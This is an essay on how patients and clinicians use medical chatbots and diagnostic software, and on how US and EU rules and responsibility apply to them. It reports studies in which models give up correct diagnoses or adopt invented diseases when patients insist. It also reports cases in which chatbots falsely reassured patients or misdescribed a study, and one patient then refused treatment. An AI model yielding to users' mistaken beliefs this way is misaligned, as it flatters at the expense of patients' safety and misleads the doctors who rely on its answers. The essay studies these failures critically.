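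### What happens when the public uses a chatbot

An algorithm can help patients only if they give it the right facts and understand its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

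The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. They also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7 percent | 99.2 percent | 90.8 percent |
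| A relevant condition came up in the participant's conversation | 65.7 percent | 67.0 percent | 73.2 percent |
| Participant listed a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5 percent | under 34.5 percent | under 34.5 percent |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of listing a relevant condition. About 43 percent of all participants' answers gave the right course of action, with no significant difference between participants with and without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time, so they were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency.

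On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95 percent to 69 percent in conversation, and then to less than 35 percent in participants' final answers. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

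Participants then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed afterwards, 38.7 percent were relevant, so their choices were little better than random picks from the suggestions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the information lost before a patient puts a question to a model the "preformulation gap". Doctors reduce this loss by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues in which the referral letter and history alone led to the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking any questions skips most of the history-taking.

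### Whether newer models do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models score higher on medical tests. OpenAI reports that its recent models are better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone needs urgent care, but this claim rests on the company's own evaluations. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that training teaches a model to continue the text it receives, not to notice what is missing from it.

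Even a model that asks good questions may not help people choose among its suggestions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The study is small, but it suggests that patients cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

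Tests without human users cannot show whether current models help the public. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the Oxford study with those models and real participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and four newer Claude and Gemini models on 17 scenarios. Their combined accuracy was 63.6 percent in one test format and 70.1 percent in another. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, which listed a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also did badly on different scenarios than people did.

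### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Many patients already have a theory about their illness when they consult a chatbot, and the chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy affects diagnosis. They rewrote 1,391 exam questions and published case reports as first-person accounts of symptoms. The model being tested read an account and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then stated a belief about the illness in each of three further turns, more insistently each time but without adding symptoms or test results.

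The patient's belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The researchers also varied how the patient argued. One patient was anxious and cited websites, another wanted to avoid a frightening diagnosis, a third cited a different AI system, and a fourth claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Two others named no disease; one asked a neutral question and the other expressed doubt.

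The study measured how often the model switched its leading diagnosis to the patient's, how often its leading diagnosis changed at all, how much its ranking shifted, and how much its accuracy fell. Across nine models, the leading diagnosis changed to the patient's wrong one in 23.2 percent of conversations and to a third diagnosis in another 19.5 percent. When the patient's belief was close to the correct diagnosis, models switched to it 32.1 percent of the time.

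| | Leading diagnosis changed, close but wrong belief | Switched to an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 percent | 2.8 percent |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3 percent | 26.2 percent |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2 percent | 50.0 percent |

The first two are the free models behind the most widely used chat assistants, so most patients would get performance at the better end of this range. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which evidently helped but did not solve the problem.

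The patient who claimed a rare disease was the most persuasive, and models switched to that patient's diagnosis in 43.0 percent of conversations. The patient who expressed doubt without suggesting an alternative changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0 percent. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much the ranking of diagnoses changed, and is zero when two rankings are identical. For Claude Sonnet 5, the distance was 0.16 after a neutral question and 0.67 after the patient expressed doubt.

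On the exam questions, a close but wrong belief lowered every model's accuracy by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points, so models often gave up correct answers. Some changes of answer did no harm, because models are often wrong about the harder case reports and the diagnosis they dropped was already wrong.

These percentages probably do not apply to real consultations. The accounts contained clinical terms that few patients would use, the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the Oxford study showed that simulated patients can be poor predictors of what people do. The results for the invented diseases are still informative, because no evidence in a case could support a disease that does not exist.

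### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

As with a watch alert, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a chatbot's agreement supports a patient's theory. The ratio is the chance that the chatbot agrees if the patient is right, divided by the chance that it agrees if the patient is wrong.

Manoranjan and colleagues' results give the second number. The first cannot exceed 100 percent, so the results set an upper limit on the ratio. Suppose a patient's theory has a 10 percent chance of being right before the patient consults the chatbot.

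| Model and patient | Agreed when the patient was wrong | Highest possible ratio | Highest chance that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, close but wrong belief | 10.7 percent | 9.3 | 51 percent |
| Average model, close but wrong belief | 32.1 percent | 3.1 | 26 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patient claiming a rare disease | 71.1 percent | 1.4 | 14 percent |

In the last row, the chatbot's agreement adds almost nothing to what the patient already believed. Yet the patient may feel much more confident, because the chatbot has restated the belief in medical language and given reasons for it. An easily swayed model can echo a doctor in the same way (see the section on reliance).

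Agreement is even weaker evidence when a patient has asked repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Luna switched to a close but wrong belief in 15.7 percent of conversations. If a patient argued for such a belief in five separate conversations with independent results, the chance that the model would agree at least once would be about 57 percent. A doctor who saw only a conversation in which it agreed would not know about the other four.

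Patients can get a more independent opinion by describing their symptoms in a new conversation without naming a disease. They may also need to turn off the chatbot's memory, since OpenAI states that ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations. Warning patients about sycophancy may not be enough on its own. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which such warnings changed how people saw the AI, but not how much it influenced them.

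### A useful lead and a false reassurance

Jauns.lv's *150 приемов и 49 врачей*, based on an article in *People*, describes Olivia, a seven-year-old American girl with hearing loss, delayed development and frequent infections. She had seen 49 specialists, who could explain some of her symptoms but found no common cause. Her mother, who works in biotechnology, gave ChatGPT the girl's medical history, test results and genetic data, along with her own observations, and asked it to look for connections. ChatGPT suggested possible immune disorders, including common variable immunodeficiency, in which the body makes too few antibodies.

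The mother asked for technical explanations and sources she could check, and did not treat what the chatbot told her as a diagnosis. She then took the results to doctors, who investigated further and had a clinical laboratory verify them independently. The account is largely hers, and it doesn't show that the doctors would have missed the cause without the chatbot. But a chatbot can plausibly help in such a case, because each specialist may see only part of a long record.

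Newspapers rarely report searches that find nothing. According to Newsbeast's *Το απόλυτο ιατρικό θαύμα*, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI used a model to analyse the genomes and clinical notes of 376 undiagnosed patients and found diagnoses for 18, or just under 5 percent. The researchers were experts with good data, so a patient searching alone is probably less likely to get a diagnosis.

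*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a better-documented example of false reassurance. A 63-year-old patient at a Swiss hospital had episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for atrial fibrillation. The doctor who performed the procedure called the episodes harmless, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they recurred. When they did, he asked ChatGPT instead. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a less serious explanation that would save him the trip.

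He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. The reply said it was, advised him to tell his doctor, and added that such problems usually pass quickly. He stayed at home until a third episode about a day later, when he called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. He recovered fully.

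When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the patient's symptom could be a stroke, it answered that this was possible and that he should not delay seeking care. In his own question, the patient had left out "stroke", the most important word, although he already had it in mind. He later called the chatbot's answer "valuable, precise and understandable" and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible".

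The chatbot in that case was ChatGPT 3.5, which is long outdated, but a lawsuit filed in July 2026 makes similar allegations about the later GPT-4o. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, Scott Winters claims that GPT-4o repeatedly told him he was safe and encouraged him to recover in a recliner before blood clots reached both his lungs. He had shared laboratory results and scans with it, so if his claims are true, more information did not prevent the error. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told CBS News, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, that ChatGPT should never replace medical care.

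### What a clinician owes the patient's chatbot opinion

Doctors have no duty to believe a chatbot, but if they refuse to look at the conversation they may miss symptoms or fears that the patient typed but has not mentioned in the surgery. A conversation can run to many pages, so the doctor can reasonably read only the conclusion and the patient's first message, and ask which part worries the patient most. To avoid anchoring on the chatbot's diagnosis, the doctor can take the history and form a provisional diagnosis before reading any of it.

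The Swiss patient's doctors could have learned more from his question than from ChatGPT's answer. A doctor who wants to know how much an opinion is worth could ask:

- What did you type first, and had you already named a disease?
- Did the answer change after you disagreed with it?
- Did you ask more than once, and did you get different answers?
- Which records or watch data did it use, and were they up to date?
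- Did you leave anything out?

Suppose the 68-year-old woman with the fluttering heart tells her doctor that a chatbot attributed the fluttering to anxiety. If she asked whether anxiety could cause it, the chatbot's answer shows only that anxiety can. If she described the fluttering without suggesting a cause, the answer is somewhat better evidence, but it still would not replace an ECG.

A doctor who disagrees with a chatbot's diagnosis should explain why. Kempt and Nagel argue that a diagnosis should explain why one opinion prevailed. This matters even more with chatbots than with hospital software, because patients can go home and follow the chatbot's advice. In a useful explanation, the doctor names a fact the chatbot lacked, or a finding that the patient would be expected to have under the chatbot's diagnosis but doesn't. The doctor also says what would change their mind, such as a fever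 or another episode of double vision. The Oxford results are a reason to be cautious about chatbot users' conclusions in general, but they don't show what is wrong with this patient's conclusion.

A doctor who explains a disagreement does not have to order every test the chatbot suggests. A cheap, safe blood test for antibodies may be reasonable for a child with constant infections, but a biopsy needs much stronger grounds. Doctors also have to limit the time they spend on transcripts, since other patients need appointments.

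Even a good explanation may not persuade a patient. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. A chatbot had convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited and misdescribed. Both contradicted the chatbot, but Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. A doctor cannot force treatment on a patient who is competent to refuse it, but can arrange another appointment soon and ask what evidence would change the patient's mind.

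## Rules that separate supporting judgement from replacing it

A doctor can correct a chatbot's mistake only after the patient has read it, but regulators can act earlier by deciding which software a company must prove safe and effective before selling it. In the United States, that decision depends partly on whether the software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. European law treats most diagnostic software as a regulated device, and will also require that its users be able to override its output.

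### The four American criteria

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The current official interpretation of that law is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January. It is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

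1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that monitors the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

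The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. For the woman with the fluttering heart, a program that looks for an irregular rhythm in her heart trace is a device, even if it examines only five intervals between beats. Once a professional has written "atrial fibrillation" in a report, another program can use that diagnosis from her record to give her doctor a ranked list of treatments without being a device, provided the doctor can review the basis of the ranking. One blood glucose result counts as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between them.

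The criterion on recommendations changed most in 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the previous guidance, from 2022, treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that such software fails the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. It illustrates this tolerance with pairs of similar programs:

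| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
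| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

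There is a good argument for tolerating single answers, since a developer could otherwise avoid regulation by adding improbable diagnoses to the list, which would waste the doctor's time and protect nobody. However, the developer now has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, which is often the question on which a doctor might disagree. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that the guidance gives no cut-off between "future" events and the next 24 hours, so a company whose software predicts heart attacks within a month cannot tell which category applies. The FDA is also only declining to enforce the rules, so it can decide to enforce them later.

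To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list its inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Two of the agency's examples show that such information can determine whether software counts as a device. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies those that best match the patient, so the FDA does not count it as a device. The agency counts the program for depression as a device because it does neither.

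### Urgency and automation bias

The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician must act fast and has no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the independent-review criterion, however well its maker documents it. The agency's example is a program that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record and raises an alarm. By this reading, alerts like those the nurses Beebe and Hart received come from a device.

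Time pressure is a good reason for stricter rules, but clinicians with plenty of time also follow bad advice. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled physicians who had more than 12 minutes for each case. Most clinicians have less time than that. A doctor who receives 60 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to check each would spend two hours checking them.

The criteria also concern how the developer intends a program to be used, not how hospitals actually use it. A company can design a program for unhurried review, and a hospital can then require staff to follow its recommendations or give them ten seconds to respond. The program itself would be unchanged, but it would now replace the judgement that justified leaving it unregulated.

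### Software for patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. Software that makes the same recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. A device does not always need review before sale, however, because under other policies the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products.

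How the law applies to a general chatbot is less clear. The definition of a device depends on whether the maker intends the product to diagnose or treat disease, and OpenAI says its health product is for neither. A patient who types in symptoms and gets a list of possible diseases may not notice the difference between this product and one intended for diagnosis.

Watches and other wearables can fall under a separate FDA policy, *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January. It covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness, such as fitness, sleep or stress management. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two legal grounds for not regulating them. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. For physical products, and for software that links lifestyle to a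 chronic disease, the rules apply but the FDA chooses not to enforce them.

In 2025 the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, on the ground that estimating blood pressure was inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The revised policy reverses that position. A wearable may now show estimates of blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without review if:

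- it does not pierce the skin or use a technology that is risky without regulation;
- its maker does not intend it for diagnosing or managing disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device;
- it does not prompt specific medical action;
- its maker has validated any values that look like clinical ones.

A wristband that estimates blood pressure with light can qualify under the FDA policy, but a glucose sensor with microneedles cannot because it pierces the skin. The maker's own testing may be enough to validate the values, so a regulator may not check them before sale. The FDA notes that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Researchers found errors in one low-cost watch, so buyers have reason to be careful.

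The policy also limits the notifications a wearable may show. If a value falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use, a notification may suggest that a professional's evaluation could help, but it must not name a disease, call the value abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. For example, if a wristband shows a blood pressure of 170/105, the notification may suggest seeing a professional but must not add that the reading is high.

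Gonzalez and Newberger object that consumers will be confused if a product tells them to seek advice without telling them why. They also find it unclear how a maker could set a "wellness" range that differs from the clinical one. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) also warns of ambiguities that may be hard to resolve in practice. The FDA presumably wants to prevent an unreviewed sensor from giving what amounts to a diagnosis, but the wearer still sees the number. A wearer who doesn't know that 170 is high may ignore the message, even though they need the explanation more than someone who does.

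Apple's reviewed feature, by contrast, flags possible hypertension but shows no blood-pressure figure. A shopper could easily assume that the product with the precise number has the better evidence.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

None of these documents was written mainly with chatbots in mind. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. The paper requests comments and changes no policy. According to the agency's web page, the paper does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

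*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests judging risk on two axes. One is what the software does, for which the paper lists four levels. The examples here are invented.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Shows a doctor a patient's risk of heart disease |
| Action-directing | Tells a patient to go to hospital now |
| Action-taking under a professional's supervision | Orders a blood test while a doctor watches |
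| Fully autonomous | Changes a drug dose with nobody watching |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A program that picks a moisturiser by itself might therefore pose less risk than one that only advises a patient about chest pain. The AMA's classification of software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous has no axis for harm.

Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA considers an answer more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "should". The agency also considers that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. That seems right, because if a chatbot told the Swiss patient with double vision that such problems soon pass, a closing line about seeing a doctor would not undo the reassurance.

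In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, accepts this point about disclaimers but complains that the paper gives companies no clear test for telling non-directive from action-directing software. The Chamber also opposes presuming that software is riskier because its user is a patient, and prefers to ask how an output leads to medical action and whether a qualified person checks it first. These are better questions than who the user is, but many chatbots would still fall into a high-risk group, because a patient at home can act on the answer with nobody checking it.

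The FDA proposes testing the software in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first run it on standard sets of test questions, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. According to Lenz, the second stage could involve past patients' data, running the software silently alongside normal care, actors playing patients, review by clinicians, or prospective studies. Test questions alone are not enough, because chatbot users in the Oxford study named relevant conditions far less often than the models did by themselves. Simulated patients were a poor substitute for those users, so a product for the public needs testing with members of the public.

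The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not answer the more basic question of when a generative AI function counts as a device.

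RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency plans to develop a policy, but Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away.

### Whether anyone can review an opaque model

Doctors can easily review the basis of some recommendations. If a program suggests a lower dose because a patient's kidney function is below a limit in a guideline, the doctor can look up both numbers and compare them. A neural network that detects cancer may instead combine hundreds of inputs using millions of numbers learned in training. Its developers can report which inputs influenced an output most, but neither they nor the doctor can follow the calculation and see why the result should indicate cancer.

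The FDA does not rule out such models. It asks for a summary of the general method, a description of the data and the results of validation studies, at a level of detail that suits the user. But it wants doctors to understand how the logic applied to their patient. One example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it is still a device because the doctor does not learn its exact inputs or the main variables behind each recommendation. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) tells companies that the more their software is a black box to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

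"Basis" can mean the causes of an output or the reasons that support it. A language model can write out reasons for a diagnosis, and a doctor can check each one against the record and the guidelines, even if those reasons did not produce the diagnosis. This check is useful because good reasons support a diagnosis wherever they came from. But it tests the argument, not the model, and a fluent argument can leave out the most important fact.

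Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments it could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified using them, while plausible explanations have often misled doctors. On this view, regulators should ask for proof that software is accurate for a defined task, and should not prefer a less accurate model just because people can interpret it.

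In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes testing, checks that small changes do not disrupt the results, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. They add that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do, because that also depends on values.

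The comparison with drugs has limits. Trials of aspirin measure what happens to patients, but studies of software often measure only whether its output matches a label. Aspirin is also the same in every hospital, while software's performance can vary. Epic's original sepsis model performed worse in independent tests than in the company's own, and the revised version needed a different threshold at each health system. Evidence that software is reliable therefore applies to the version tested and to similar patients, and the software needs testing again if either changes.

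Explanations can also reveal errors in models that score well. The models that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays did better than chance, but no one who saw what they were relying on would trust them to study knees. Developers and auditors have the time and data to investigate this way, but a doctor with one patient and one highlighted image usually does not. In the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

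The American exemption can be reconciled with London's view. The regulator can leave software to doctors if they can check its recommendations themselves, and otherwise treat it as a device and demand evidence that it is reliable. Classifying an opaque model as a device therefore doesn't count against it. The exemption is weaker for the software it leaves to doctors, because it assumes that busy people will find the fault in poor advice even when a clear explanation accompanies it.

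### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's medical device law requires outside assessment before sale for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Developers must design it so that users can interpret its output, and must provide instructions that state its accuracy and known limits.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override that output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

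The Act's requirement of authority goes further than the American guidance, which covers what a professional can know but not what a hospital lets them do. A nurse may fully understand an alert but lack the authority to set it aside without a doctor's permission. But the Act leaves open how much time counts as support, and a hospital could formally comply by providing a training course and a "reject" button.

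These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The date for devices may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most of these duties would apply only through device law.

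Patients get less from the Act than clinicians do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But the right covers a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and pricing health insurance, not regulated products in general. A patient whose scan goes through cancer-detection software would have no such right unless the software also has a listed use.

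### Telling patients about the software

A patient can ask about a reading only after learning that there was one. Joshua Hatherley nevertheless argues that clinicians have no general ethical duty to disclose that they used machine learning, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2025). He rejects four arguments for such a duty:

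- **Risk:** the software may be wrong or biased, and patients should know the risks they run.
- **Rights:** patients may refuse to have a machine diagnose them, and need to know about it to do so.
- **Materiality:** a reasonable patient would consider the information important.
- **Autonomy:** patients cannot choose freely without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of these supports disclosing every use. Doctors do not tell patients about every risk calculator or reference site they consult, although these can also be wrong. A patient told only that "AI helped to read your scan" does not learn how often it errs. Hatherley also warns that compulsory disclosure could harm patients by helping hospitals and manufacturers avoid accountability. After a bad outcome, they could point out that the patient knew about the software and agreed to its use.

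That warning applies mainly to disclosure that also counts as consent to the risk. A law can require hospitals to inform patients and also provide that doing so does not excuse the hospital from responsibility. The rights argument is harder to dismiss when software acts with little human involvement. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, and patients can use that right only if they know that AI is involved.

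In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu take a middle position, in which disclosure would depend on how much harm the tool could do and whether patients could do anything with the information. By that test, a hospital need not tell patients about software that puts scans in order for a radiologist who will read them all the same day. But the hospital that treated Kathryn should have told her about her opioid-risk scores, because they affected her treatment and only she knew that some of the prescriptions were for her dogs.

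Some American states have already written rules on AI and clinical judgement into law. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. Texas goes further and, since September 2025, has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients that they use it.

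California's exception is based on the assumption that a doctor's review makes disclosure unnecessary. If a doctor approves 50 messages in ten minutes, the patient gets neither a label nor much of a review. Texas's rule avoids this problem, but patients would learn little about any particular reading from a general notice on a registration form.

### What it takes to challenge a reading

Contestability means that a patient or clinician can, in practice, challenge a reading and have someone review it. Ploug and Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that patients should be able to get information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between it and the professionals. This information is more useful than an account of the model's inner workings, because a patient who doesn't understand a neural network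 can still see that the record lists a medicine she stopped taking.

When a decision is fully automated and significantly affects someone, European data-protection law gives that person some rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. These rights may not apply if a doctor makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose staff always follow a score, though credit and medicine differ enough that this is uncertain.

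Using a right to complain also takes skills that not every patient has. *Epistemic conflict in neurodevelopmental assessment* (Adamou, Clayton and Kyriakidou, 2026) analysed all 51 written requests for a second opinion that one NHS service received in 2025. The writers had sought a diagnosis of ADHD or autism, but the service had concluded that they did not meet the criteria. These disputes were about clinicians' assessments, but a patient who contests a software reading would face similar demands.

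Of the letters, 98 percent used clinical terms and argued over how they applied, and two-thirds offered evidence from the writer's life or experience of medication. To make a convincing case, people had to organise years of history, quote the assessment and match their difficulties to formal criteria. Someone with severe ADHD may be unable to do this. If they do manage it, a well-organised letter about being disorganised can look like evidence against them. Adamou and colleagues call this the competence paradox and found it in 86 percent of the letters.

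They call this procedural injustice, because the procedure filters out people whose impairment stops them from writing such a letter. The argument is persuasive, but the study included only people who did write, so it cannot show how many others gave up. An analysis of letters also does not establish that reviewers held good writing against anyone.

A reviewer would be wrong to count a well-written letter against the request. The sender may have spent weeks on it, or had help from a relative or a chatbot, so the letter is weak evidence of how they cope at work. The reviewer may also be counting the same evidence twice. If they know that one in five past requests succeeded, that figure already comes from people who could write a good letter, so lowering the estimate again because this letter is also good would be unjustified.

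Other barriers are unrelated to a patient's illness. For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI. Seventeen belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. Participants worried about being shut out by disability, language, cost or lack of technical skill, and thought regulators had the main responsibility for preventing such harms. The researchers chose participants for the variety of their views, so the study shows what people worry about but not how common those worries are.

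The same study describes DAISY, a system being tested in an English emergency department. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, the software suggests possible illnesses and tests, and a practitioner approves, changes or rejects its suggestions. If the practitioner shows patients what the system recorded and asks whether it is right, someone who misread a question can say so on the spot, without writing a letter.

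When a conversation cannot settle a dispute, a hospital could accept spoken requests for a review and let a nurse or relative make one for the patient. It should give the patient the data behind the software's reading without waiting to be asked. The reviewer needs the authority to change the result and should examine the patient before seeing the software's output. Rerunning the program on the same data would usually give the same answer.

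## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

If a review comes too late to prevent harm, the patient may want an explanation, an investigation or money. Different people may owe each of these, under different rules.

### Blame, discipline and compensation

Moral responsibility for a wrong diagnosis means deserving blame for it. People usually deserve blame only for harm they could foresee and had some power to prevent. Professional accountability means having to explain one's work to patients, and to employers and licensing bodies, which can discipline a doctor even if no patient is harmed. Legal liability means having to compensate an injured person, and it does not always depend on blame. For example, a hospital usually has to pay for an employee's mistake at work, however carefully it chose and trained them.

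Suppose a radiologist approves 50 software readings in ten minutes without looking at the scans, and all 50 happen to be right. A licensing board could discipline her, but no patient has a claim. Another radiologist studies a scan carefully and misses a tumour that most of his colleagues would also have missed. He probably deserves no blame and owes no damages, but he still owes the patient an honest explanation. Software cannot apologise, lose a licence or pay damages, so when it contributes to an error, people or organisations have to answer for it.

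### Whether a machine's error is anyone's fault

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", meaning that they cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. For a diagnostic program that misses a cancer, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they controlled its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The developers did not write the rule that produced the error, because the model derived it from data, and they could not foresee what it would do with this scan.
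3. The hospital chose the program but had no control over individual results.
4. The clinician could not see how the program reached its answer, or tell this answer from the many correct ones.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

People can be responsible for a wrong diagnosis without having foreseen that particular error. The developers of a program with a sensitivity of 90 percent know that it will miss about one in ten patients with the disease, even though they can't know which ones. They can warn buyers, choose another threshold or decide not to sell the program for that purpose. A hospital can foresee that a program tested only on adults may fail on children, and a clinician who cannot inspect the model can still look at the scan. Each of them made a decision that affected how likely the error was, and can answer for that decision.

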